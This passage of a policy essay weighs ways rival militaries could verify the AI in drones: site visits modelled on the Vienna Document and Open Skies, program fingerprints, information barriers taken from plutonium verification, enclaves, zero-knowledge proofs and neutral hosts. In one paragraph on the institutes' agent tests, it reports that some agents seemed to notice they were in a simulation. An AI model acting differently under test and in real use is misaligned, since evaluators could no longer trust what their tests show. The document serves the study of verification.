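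Miotto argues in *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* that states should build on the Vienna Document when they design confidence-building measures for military AI. But the document's demonstration rule, which covers new types of weapon, would need a different trigger. If an army installs software that lets a ten-year-old drone select its own targets, the drone looks the same from outside and isn't a new type of weapon. A rule for AI could instead require a demonstration the first time a weapon gains a listed function, such as selecting targets without an operator.

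The document weakened because its members couldn't agree on updating it. Proposals from around 2016 included more inspections and independent fact-finding missions. The Russian think tank PIR Center (2022) thought Moscow could meet some Western concerns without modernising the text, for instance by being more open about unannounced readiness checks. It also suggested a workshop on military technologies. According to the encyclopaedia article *Vienna Document*, 43 states declared in December 2020 that they wanted an update, but none followed. In February 2022 Ukraine used the document's 48-hour procedure to ask about the Russian troops near its border and, according to its foreign minister, got no answer. Russia invaded that month and stopped supplying data the following year. The demonstrations had no bearing on these events because showing other states a new tank doesn't reveal where its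 owner plans to send it.

### Open Skies and its deliberately limited cameras

The Treaty on Open Skies, which 26 NATO and former Warsaw Pact states signed in 1992, came closer to a test in which the visitor chooses the inputs. It let them fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory and photograph what they liked. Each state had to accept a set number of flights a year. Spain's quota was four, and no single state could use more than two, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

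A visiting crew gave at least 72 hours' notice and then presented a flight plan. The host could propose changes for reasons such as weather or flight safety but couldn't put any area off limits. The mission had to end within 96 hours of the crew's arrival. The host could also insist that the visitors use the host's aircraft, which was known as the taxi option.

The treaty deliberately limited the resolution of the sensors. *When better resolution is not good the treaty on open skies*, a conference paper from the US Air Force, describes a separate limit for each of four sensor types. Ordinary and video cameras could show details no smaller than 30 centimetres, enough to tell a tank from a lorry. The limits were 50 centimetres for infrared sensors and three metres for radar. Specialists from the member states certified each aircraft and its sensors beforehand. Both sides received copies of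 the pictures, and other members could buy them, so a small country without satellites could get the same evidence as a large one.

After the treaty entered into force in 2002, its members made more than 1,500 flights. The disputes were mostly about access. Russia limited the length of flights over Kaliningrad, its territory between Poland and Lithuania, and refused flights close to its border with two breakaway regions of Georgia. The United States called these violations and restricted some Russian flights in return. American critics also complained that Russia was using its flights to map American infrastructure, the kind of leakage the resolution limit was supposed to contain. President Trump announced in May 2020 that the United States would leave, and it did that November. Russia followed in December 2021, and the other members kept the treaty without its two most important parties.

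By then commercial satellites offered sharper pictures, showing details as small as 25 centimetres, so the flights added little for a government that could buy satellite pictures. The flights still gave both sides the same pictures from a camera that both had checked, which would be useful in a dispute.

An AI visit could copy much of this design. The two sides would decide in advance how much detail an answer may contain, such as the single total for a batch of 300 pictures. The host would supply the computer, visitors would inspect it first, and both would keep the pictures and the total. The notice period would be a bigger problem for AI visits. The Congressional Research Service (2016) points out that 72 hours gave the host time to suspend a sensitive exercise. A host could easily replace a drone's software in that time, though it couldn't move an air base.

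### What the AI institutes have tested together

The closest example in AI is civilian, and almost all the countries involved are friendly to each other. In 2024 a group of governments set up a network of AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models. The network took its current name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, after a meeting in San Diego, with Britain as coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*. Its ten members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China isn't a member and took no part in the network's three published joint exercises.

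In the first exercise, in October and November 2024, American, British and Singaporean testers all ran Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone can download. Their scores on school mathematics problems differed by more than five percentage points. The testers compared code and logs and found that they had limited the length of the model's answers and extracted its final answers differently. According to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), Singapore's score then rose from 89.9% to 96.2%. On a reading test, the American score was 82.7 and the British 73.3, partly because the Americans had spent longer improving their instructions to the model. Even though the three governments were friendly, they needed weekly meetings and full access to each other's records to sort out these differences.

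The second exercise, from 2025, tested safeguards in different languages. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that the institutes translated over 6,000 prompts on subjects such as privacy and violent crime. Even within one language, reviewers using the same detailed guide sometimes disagreed about the same answer, according to Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*.

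The latest exercise tested agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. The network published the results in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Nine members took part, not including the United States. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on hacking. The full report, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), identifies the models only by letters.

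Two of its findings matter for military visits. On 45 of the 79 hacking tasks in one set, a model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. A visitor who watched a single attempt at one of those tasks could have concluded either that the model was capable of it or that it wasn't. Some agents also showed signs of detecting that they were in a simulation. One created false personal data as instructed, then added that people should use such simulations responsibly. If a model can distinguish a test from real use, it may behave differently in each, even if nobody designed it to cheat on tests, as Volkswagen did with its cars.

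Members also had unequal control over the agent tests. Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud, but Adan and colleagues found no record that either Kenya or Canada ran a model itself. Friendly institutes can work this way, but a rival that sent pictures and got only answers back would have to trust the host's computer.

Bilateral work has sometimes gone further. American and British testers had access to OpenAI's o1 for a limited period before its release in December 2024, according to NIST, the US standards agency. More recently, Singapore and South Korea jointly tested agents on 12 realistic tasks to see whether they leak data, as Singapore AISI's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026* (2026) reports. The network met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first best-practice guidance, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*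 (2026).

There is little sign that China will join. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff, 2026) concludes that China wants to build alternative institutions. China also has no single counterpart to the American testing centre, because several agencies share supervision of AI, according to *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* (Lee and Hedlin, 2026). Bessent's November remarks, as quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), don't mention access to systems. War on the Rocks notes that the agreed dialogue and incident channel include no means of verification.

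### When the program changes after the visit

A visit produces evidence about the version that visitors saw. If engineers retrain the drone's program every two months, one visit a year covers at most one version in six.

A partial remedy is to record a fingerprint of the program, a short string that a hash function calculates from the file. The string is the same length whatever the size of the file, 64 characters in one common scheme. Changing a single digit in the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same string. Nobody can learn anything useful about how the program works from the string. Before the test, engineers from both sides would watch the computer calculate the fingerprint, and both would sign a record that links it to the results. On a later visit, they would calculate the fingerprint again on several drones picked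 at random.

If 30% of the drones had different software, checking five would have an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of finding at least one of them. This assumes the host didn't reinstall the old program after hearing that visitors were coming. The visitors also have to trust that the computer calculated the fingerprint from the program it actually runs, because a dishonest host could fake one.

The fingerprint has to cover more than the weights. In the institutes' first exercise, different settings around a model changed one score by six points. On a drone, a small change to the monitor's alarm setting could matter as much as retraining. But if the fingerprint covers everything, it will change with each harmless correction, and visitors will mostly find mismatches. They would also learn how often the host updates its drones. If a drone crashed on their side of the border, they could check whether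 it carried the version they had tested. That could help an honest host prove its account of an accident, but the rival would also learn whether the blind spots it had found were still there.

Returning visitors can test the system's behaviour instead of its files. They could bring back some of the earlier pictures, plus others they had held in reserve, and see whether the error rate had changed. This allows for harmless updates, but each visit reveals more. It is also very hard to ensure that the results are informative outside the settings tested, according to Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit, in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

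The best remedy may be to show visitors the parts that change least. An army could put the drone's border limit on a separate chip that the recognition program can't override or rewrite. Visitors could watch the chip stop the drone at an invented border, and the result would still hold after the recognition program had been retrained many times. The host would still have to hide how the drone works out its position, since an enemy could use that to feed it a false position at the border.

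### When a visit beats a written report

A visit, like a doctrine briefing, mainly affects how the rival reacts to an accident, since watching the host's drone doesn't make it safer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an accident is 2% a year. A good written report on the border limit cuts the harm from an accident from 1,000 units to 950, because the rival half believes it. An observed test cuts it to 900, so the test is worth an extra 0.02 × 50 = 1 unit for each year its result stays valid. If information leaked during the visit does the host 3 units of harm, the test beats the report only if its result stays valid for more than three years. A result for a chip might last that long. For software that engineers replace every two months, the extra gain is only about 0.17 units, so the written report is the better choice.

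Visitors could prevent accidents directly by finding a fault that the host had missed and reporting it, which is a large part of the value of outside testing in civilian AI. But a rival's engineers might keep the fault to themselves, and the host would then be worse off than if nobody had looked.

A military could also overstate what a visit showed. "Foreign experts have tested our drone" could refer to a staged flight in good weather. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for outside evaluators of AI companies to disclose their methods and the nature of their access. Rival militaries could agree to publish, after every visit, a one-sentence statement of who chose the test conditions and which version of the drone flew.

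For most claims about a drone, a specific written report is enough. An observed test makes sense for a safety function that the rival doubts and that rarely changes, such as a recall signal or a border limit. Visitors could choose some of the test conditions, such as the drone's speed and direction as it approaches the border. They shouldn't get query access to the recognition program, or its weights, unless it belongs to a cheap commercial drone that neither army uses.

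## Neutral third parties and limited disclosure

An engineer who visits a rival military to check that its drone stops at a border also sees how the drone flies and how good its crew is. A neutral third party could do the check instead and tell the engineer's military only the result, for example that the drone stopped at the line in all 40 attempts. That military would have to trust the third party to report accurately, and the drone's owner would have to trust it to keep everything else secret.

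### Four jobs for a third party

| Job | What the third party does | What the drone's owner trusts it to do | What the rival trusts it to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding reports | Keeps a sealed failure report and opens it only in an agreed case, such as a crash across the border | Keep the report secret until then | Open it when the case arises, even if the owner objects |
| Running tests | Runs the owner's recognition program on the rival's pictures | Keep no copy of the program | Keep no copy of the pictures, and give the true score |
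| Certifying a process | Reads internal records and confirms that testers checked the installed version | Say nothing else about what it read | Notice forged or missing records |
| Publishing pooled findings | Combines failure reports from several armies and names the common causes | Publish nothing that points to one army | Count correctly |

In all four jobs, the third party depends on what the armies give it. If an army never records its near misses, a vault for failure reports won't contain them.

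When only two armies report their failures, even a ranking of the causes can reveal which army had them. If the third party reports that lighting was the most common cause, an army that had no lighting failures knows the other army had them. The pilots who report to NASA are harder to identify because there are many of them.

Certification depends most on trusting people. An inspector can't forget the test records she has read, so the military that owns them has to rely on her discretion, as a company relies on its accountant's. Running tests is the job where a machine can replace much of that trust, and governments have already tried something similar with plutonium.

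### The Trilateral Initiative

In the Trilateral Initiative, from 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear material, studied how the agency could check plutonium from dismantled weapons without learning how the weapons worked.

In an American trial in 1967–69, inspectors watched the dismantling of 40 real warheads mixed with 32 fakes. The government concluded that such open access would reveal classified information, according to Hafemeister in *US nuclear security cooperation with Russia and transparency*. Even a brief measurement can reveal details about a warhead's material. In 1989 Soviet and American scientists held a gamma-ray detector near a Soviet warhead on the cruiser Slava for 24 minutes and could tell from traces of one isotope that its uranium had been in a reactor before enrichment.

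The three parties considered every measurement method they could find, and concluded that each could reveal weapon secrets if inspectors saw the raw data, as Shea (2001), in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative*, explains. Thomas Shea ran the IAEA's office for the project. The parties therefore agreed that the inspectors would get answers to only three questions:

- Is there plutonium in the container?
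- Is it weapons-grade?
- Is there more of it than an agreed minimum?

An information barrier would produce the answers. The owner places the sealed container in a shielded box, where one instrument measures gamma rays and another counts neutrons. A computer inside compares the results with published limits and turns on a green or red light for each question. In the AVNG, the Russian-built prototype, the limits were 2 kilograms of plutonium and a ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1, according to *Testing the AVNG*. If anyone opens the box during a measurement, a watchdog circuit shuts the system down.

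Three green lights show that the container holds a certain amount of weapons-grade plutonium, but not that the plutonium came from a warhead. According to Shea's *The Trilateral Initiative*, the parties had considered verifying the warheads themselves, and even following them from the missile onwards, but chose a more modest goal because of the security problems. They also informally set the amount of cheating that would matter at about 1% of the monitored stock.

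### Trusting a box that one side built

Each side wanted to be the last to inspect the boxes. If each country built its own and certified that they leaked nothing, the inspectors would have to wonder whether the green light showed a real result or was simply controlled by a switch. Having the IAEA supply the box was no better, because the inspected country would examine it by secret methods and might never return it or explain what was wrong, according to *Verification Is Possible* (Mayhew, 2021).

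In 2012 three scientists at Los Alamos described a way around this. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, propose these steps:

1. The two sides design the box together and allow no part that either of them doesn't understand.
2. They make several identical copies, and the owner checks every copy for leaks.
3. The inspectors pick one copy at random for the measurement and at least one more to take home.
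4. At home they can take their copy apart and compare it with the drawings.
5. Both sides test the chosen copy on site, and then use it.

An owner is much less likely to get away with tampering if the inspectors take home more copies. Suppose there are ten copies and that taking one apart always reveals any tampering. If the inspectors use one copy and take home another, an owner who rigs five of the ten has a 28% chance that the copy they use is rigged and the one they take home is clean. If they take home three, the owner's best chance falls to 13%.

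The prototype also had an open mode, in which it measured unclassified material and displayed all the data, so that observers could see the instruments working before it switched to showing only lights. When the Americans demonstrated a similar device to a Russian delegation, the Russians chose which sample to measure a second time, according to *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration*.

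MacArthur and his colleagues find it hard to imagine how inspectors could put a test sample in the box without the owner knowing which sample it was. A rigged box could therefore still pass the test, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests.

### Why nobody used it

By November 2001 the two countries had almost settled on a model agreement, according to Shea. But both had new presidents who were less interested, and a separate plutonium deal in 2000 had already taken much of the attention. Shea said the incoming administrations decided to "call it a success, and walk away". VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014) reports that individual countries were supposed to negotiate their own agreements with the IAEA but never did.

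Mayhew thinks the remaining problems were solvable. They included trust in the equipment, the conditions for releasing material from monitoring, and the cost, which one unofficial estimate put at $10 million a year. He also thinks the project was easy to drop because the governments had labelled it a feasibility study.

American and Russian scientists kept working on the box anyway and demonstrated it in the Russian weapons city of Sarov in June 2009, according to *AVNG system demonstration*.

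### Checking a match without recording the secret

The Trilateral box measured the secret and then hid it, so a flaw in the box could have revealed it. In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a system that never records the secret. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

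An earlier paper, Glaser, Barak and Goldston's *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, explains the idea with marbles. Alice wants to show Bob that two bags contain the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts the same secret number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob picks nine pairs and counts the marbles in each bucket. If the two buckets match in all nine pairs, they probably match in the tenth. Alice then empties one bag into each of the last two buckets, and Bob counts again. If the totals are equal, the bags held the same number of marbles, but Bob can't work out that number because he never knew how many were already in the buckets.

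In a warhead inspection, neutrons replace the marbles, and the buckets are detectors in which passing neutrons leave bubbles. The steps below follow *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016), but most of the numbers are invented and each warhead has only one detector. A real inspection would use many detectors per warhead, one for each point of an X-ray-like picture.

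1. The inspector already believes that one warhead is genuine, perhaps because she chose the missile it came from. The owner says that a second warhead is identical.
2. With nothing in the way, the neutron beam would leave 1,200 bubbles in a detector. Behind a genuine warhead it leaves only 700. The owner, working alone, therefore puts 500 bubbles in each of two detectors beforehand.
3. The inspector decides at random which detector goes behind which warhead.
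4. The owner turns on the beam, and both sides count the bubbles. If the warheads match, each detector shows about 1,200.

The inspector could have predicted the count of 1,200 before the inspection, so she learns nothing about the design from it. The counts vary by chance, typically by about 35 (the square root of 1,200), and this variation doesn't depend on the warhead either.

Suppose the second warhead is a fake that lets more neutrons through and leaves 900 bubbles. With 500 already in the detector, the total is 1,400, far too many to be due to chance. The owner could prepare a special detector with only 300 bubbles for the fake, but half the time the inspector will put that detector behind the genuine warhead, where it will show 1,000. After five rounds with fresh detectors, a cheat has a 1 in 32 chance of escaping detection, or about 3%. Glaser and Goldston (2015) similarly give 95%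 confidence after the fifth round.

Philippe and his colleagues tried the method on patterns of aluminium and steel cubes under a hood, and could confirm matching patterns and detect altered ones. These patterns are much simpler than a warhead, and the method has two weaknesses that better detectors won't remove. It needs one object that everyone accepts as genuine, and it protects the secret only if the owner follows the procedure. A cheat who gets caught exposes part of the picture, which may deter cheating, but an honest owner who loads a detector wrongly could also expose part of it.

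Matching is much easier for software. The fingerprints described in the last section already show whether two files are the same without revealing their contents. Because rivals might distrust each other's fingerprint formulas, *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) combines formulas so that neither side has to rely on the other's. Its prototype includes a Russian standard, and an American-Chinese version could include a Chinese one. Fingerprints can't show how well a hidden program performs.

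### A secret model and a secret test

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built what amounts to an information barrier for AI. It uses an enclave, a closed-off part of a computer whose memory the processor encrypts so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The processor also signs a statement of exactly which software the enclave started with.

The model's owner and the tester both check this signature. The owner then sends in the model, encrypted so that only the enclave can open it, and the tester sends in the test questions and scoring code the same way. The enclave runs the test and releases one overall result, signed together with the fingerprints of the model, the questions and the code. Neither party sees the other's material.

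The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small language model with 8 billion parameters, on 500 questions from each of three tests. It produced fewer than 2 tokens (word fragments) a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics processor. 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of 12 cents, about 48 times as much. The researchers expect that graphics processors with built-in enclaves could cut the difference to about five times.

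They also had to compress the model to fit it into the enclave. The compressed version scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the full version on the graphics processor. If an army had to compress its drone's program for such a test, the result would cover only the compressed version.

Even if each run returns only an overall score, a tester who is allowed many runs can work out the result for one picture by comparing scores with and without it, just as the two averages revealed the result in fog. The parties would have to agree on how many runs to allow and on a minimum number of pictures in each.

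Everyone also has to trust the company that made the secure hardware, which for the prototype was Amazon. The Chinese military wouldn't send a weapon's program to an Amazon computer, and the Pentagon wouldn't use a Chinese one. Schnabl and colleagues point out that the parties can run the test on several makes of hardware, and each can rely on the result from the one it trusts. This makes the results more credible but also makes a leak more likely, because breaking any one enclave is enough to expose the material.

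Two militaries may do better to rely less on the chip and more on physical security. They could use the Los Alamos procedure with cheaper equipment. They could buy ten ordinary computers, choose one at random for the test, and take several of the others home to dismantle. They could then run the test with no outside connection and destroy the computer afterwards in front of both delegations.

### Proofs that need no box

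The model's owner can run the test on its own computer and produce a cryptographic proof, a short file showing that the hidden model got the claimed score. Anyone can check the file without having to trust the owner's computer.

The design in *zkLLMPoT* (2026) keeps the model's weights secret but makes public its architecture, a fingerprint-like commitment to the weights, the test texts and the score. A rival that used this method would therefore have to show its test pictures to the army it was testing. To stop that army from training on them, the rival could reveal them only after the army had committed to its weights. But it could do this only once with each set, and the pictures would still show what the rival's cameras can see.

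Proofs also take a lot of computing. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed one existing system on a 7-billion-parameter language model. Producing the proof for one run took 388 seconds, and checking it took 2.4 seconds. At that rate, proving 3,000 runs would take about 13 days. *DiFR* (2025) cites a slower system that needs about 2,646 seconds per token. It also cites an estimate that proving a single 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would take 18 days.

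Memory can also be a limit. In *NanoZK* (2026), which proves a model layer by layer, one kind of component needed more than 128 gigabytes of memory at a width of 512, which is narrow for a language model. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025), however, claims that its method can handle DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, and that the proof stays the same size however large the model is.

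Much faster methods exist, but they offer less protection. *Towards Verifiable AI* proposes one that takes milliseconds, but it rests on weaker assumptions and includes some of the model's weights in the proof, so rivals could not use it with each other.

These figures are for language models. A recognition program that fits on a drone may be a hundred times smaller, so proofs might already be feasible for it, but this would need to be tested. For now, the locked room looks more practical, mainly because it can keep both the program and the pictures secret.

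### What "passed 3,000 trials without failure" would mean

Suppose the third party runs the test in the locked room and publishes only that the program with a certain fingerprint passed 3,000 trials without failure. This shows that one exact program made no mistakes, as the parties defined them, on one fixed set of pictures. By the rule of three, its failure rate on similar pictures is probably below 0.1%.

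The sentence doesn't show that the drones in the field carry this program, or that their operators would notice a mistake. It also doesn't identify who chose the pictures, which can affect how useful the result is.

As with a visit, an owner who chose the pictures may have avoided the hard cases, and a rival who chose them may be spying. If all 3,000 pictures showed tanks under one kind of netting, the rival would learn whether that netting works even from a single pass or fail. The third party could choose the pictures itself, but it would need its own collection and a good idea of how drones fail.

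A mixture seems best. Each side and the third party could supply 1,000 pictures each, with a limit of, say, 50 for any one combination of weather, ground and camouflage. The conclusion a reader draws from the result would then depend on whose pictures they trust. If the rival trusts only its own 1,000 pictures, it can conclude that the failure rate is below 0.3%. If it also trusts the third party's, the bound falls to 0.15%. The third party would have to look at the pictures to enforce the limit, so each side should send only pictures it can safely reveal.

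The third party should also publish the number of attempts, since an owner who can retry in secret will eventually pass. The mixture should change from year to year, because a drone developer who knows the list of conditions could neglect everything that isn't on it. Glaser, Barak and Goldston warn of a similar problem with warheads, where once inspectors fix their thresholds, the owner knows exactly which kinds of cheating will go undetected.

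### Who could host

No organisation does this work for military AI. The grades below are rough judgements about four kinds of candidate:

| Host | Technical skill | Security against spying | Acceptability to both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN body | Low at first: it would have to hire nearly everyone | Doubtful, with staff from many countries | Fairly good, since both are members |
| Red Cross | Low in machine learning | Discreet people, but modest defences against state hackers | Good for reports on harm to civilians, poor for testing weapons |
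| Neutral state | Good in a few cases, such as Switzerland or Singapore | Best, with its own police and counter-intelligence | Depends on whose weapons it buys |
| University consortium | Highest | Worst, with open campuses and changing staff | Good for methods, poor for weapon data |

The best argument for a UN body is that in 1996 the United States and Russia were both willing to let IAEA inspectors near their plutonium. But the IAEA had decades of experience with nuclear measurements by then, and a new AI body would have no comparable experience. The new body would probably also employ Americans and Chinese, and each government would suspect the other's nationals of passing information home.

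The International Committee of the Red Cross has experience keeping secrets from governments, because it visits prisoners of war and reports its findings confidentially. It might be a good place to deposit an account of how a drone killed a farmer. It would be poorly suited to testing the drone, since it campaigns for legal limits on autonomous weapons and would not want to certify one. It also disclosed in 2022 that hackers had broken into its data on more than 500,000 people.

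A neutral state can provide the guards and the buildings. Switzerland hosted the first official American-Chinese talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. But official neutrality doesn't guarantee that both sides can trust the host. For decades the Swiss company Crypto AG sold encryption machines to foreign governments while the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned it and could read much of the traffic. Chinese officials will remember that. Singapore has the technical skill, and its AI safety institute has led joint tests with other countries, but its air force flies American fighters, which could make China doubt its neutrality.

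No single candidate is suited to every part of the job, so it makes sense to divide the work. A neutral state could provide the locked room and the guards. University researchers could write the testing software in public, where both militaries can examine it, and never enter the room while it holds secrets. Officers from both sides would watch the test and each other. The two militaries would then hardly need to trust the host with their secrets, so the Crypto AG precedent would be less of a concern.

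### One target for every spy

An intermediary that collects secrets from two militaries gives spies a single place to attack. This risk is greatest for an archive of failure reports, which would list both sides' weaknesses and interest other countries' intelligence services too.

Suppose, using invented numbers, the vault holds 20 reports, the theft of each would do 30 units of harm, and the chance of a break-in is 5% a year. The expected harm is 0.05 × 20 × 30 = 30 units a year. It would also be 30 if the reports were kept in 20 separate places, each with the same chance of a break-in. But spies would gain more from breaking into the vault, so they will try harder. If that raises the chance to 15%, the expected harm triples to 90.

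The most effective remedy is to hold less. If those 20 reports arrive evenly over five years and the vault deletes each one after three months, a thief will usually find only one. (A spy who stays in the system unnoticed will still see them all, as they arrive.)

Often, no third party has to hold the report. An army could write its report, add a long random string, and give the rival only a cryptographic hash of the result. The random string keeps anyone from using the hash to check guesses at the text. If a drone later crashes and the army claims that it found and repaired the fault in March, it can show the report and the string, and the rival can check that the text hasn't changed. The hash can't force the army to show a report that makes it look bad. Only a third party that already has the text can do that, and few armies would agree to such an arrangement for their most serious faults.

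Tests are easier to protect because nothing has to remain afterwards. The Los Alamos design rules require the measuring box to contain no secrets when it is switched off. A test computer that the two sides destroy after use meets the same standard, so a spy would have to be in the room during the test. The owner can also insist on holding the test on its own territory, as the Trilateral Initiative planned for plutonium, so that only the rival's test pictures have to travel.

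Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on what the army would otherwise do with the material. If it would have given the material directly to its rival, using an intermediary can hardly make the leak worse. If it would have kept the material to itself, the intermediary adds a new risk, and the assurance it provides has to justify that risk.
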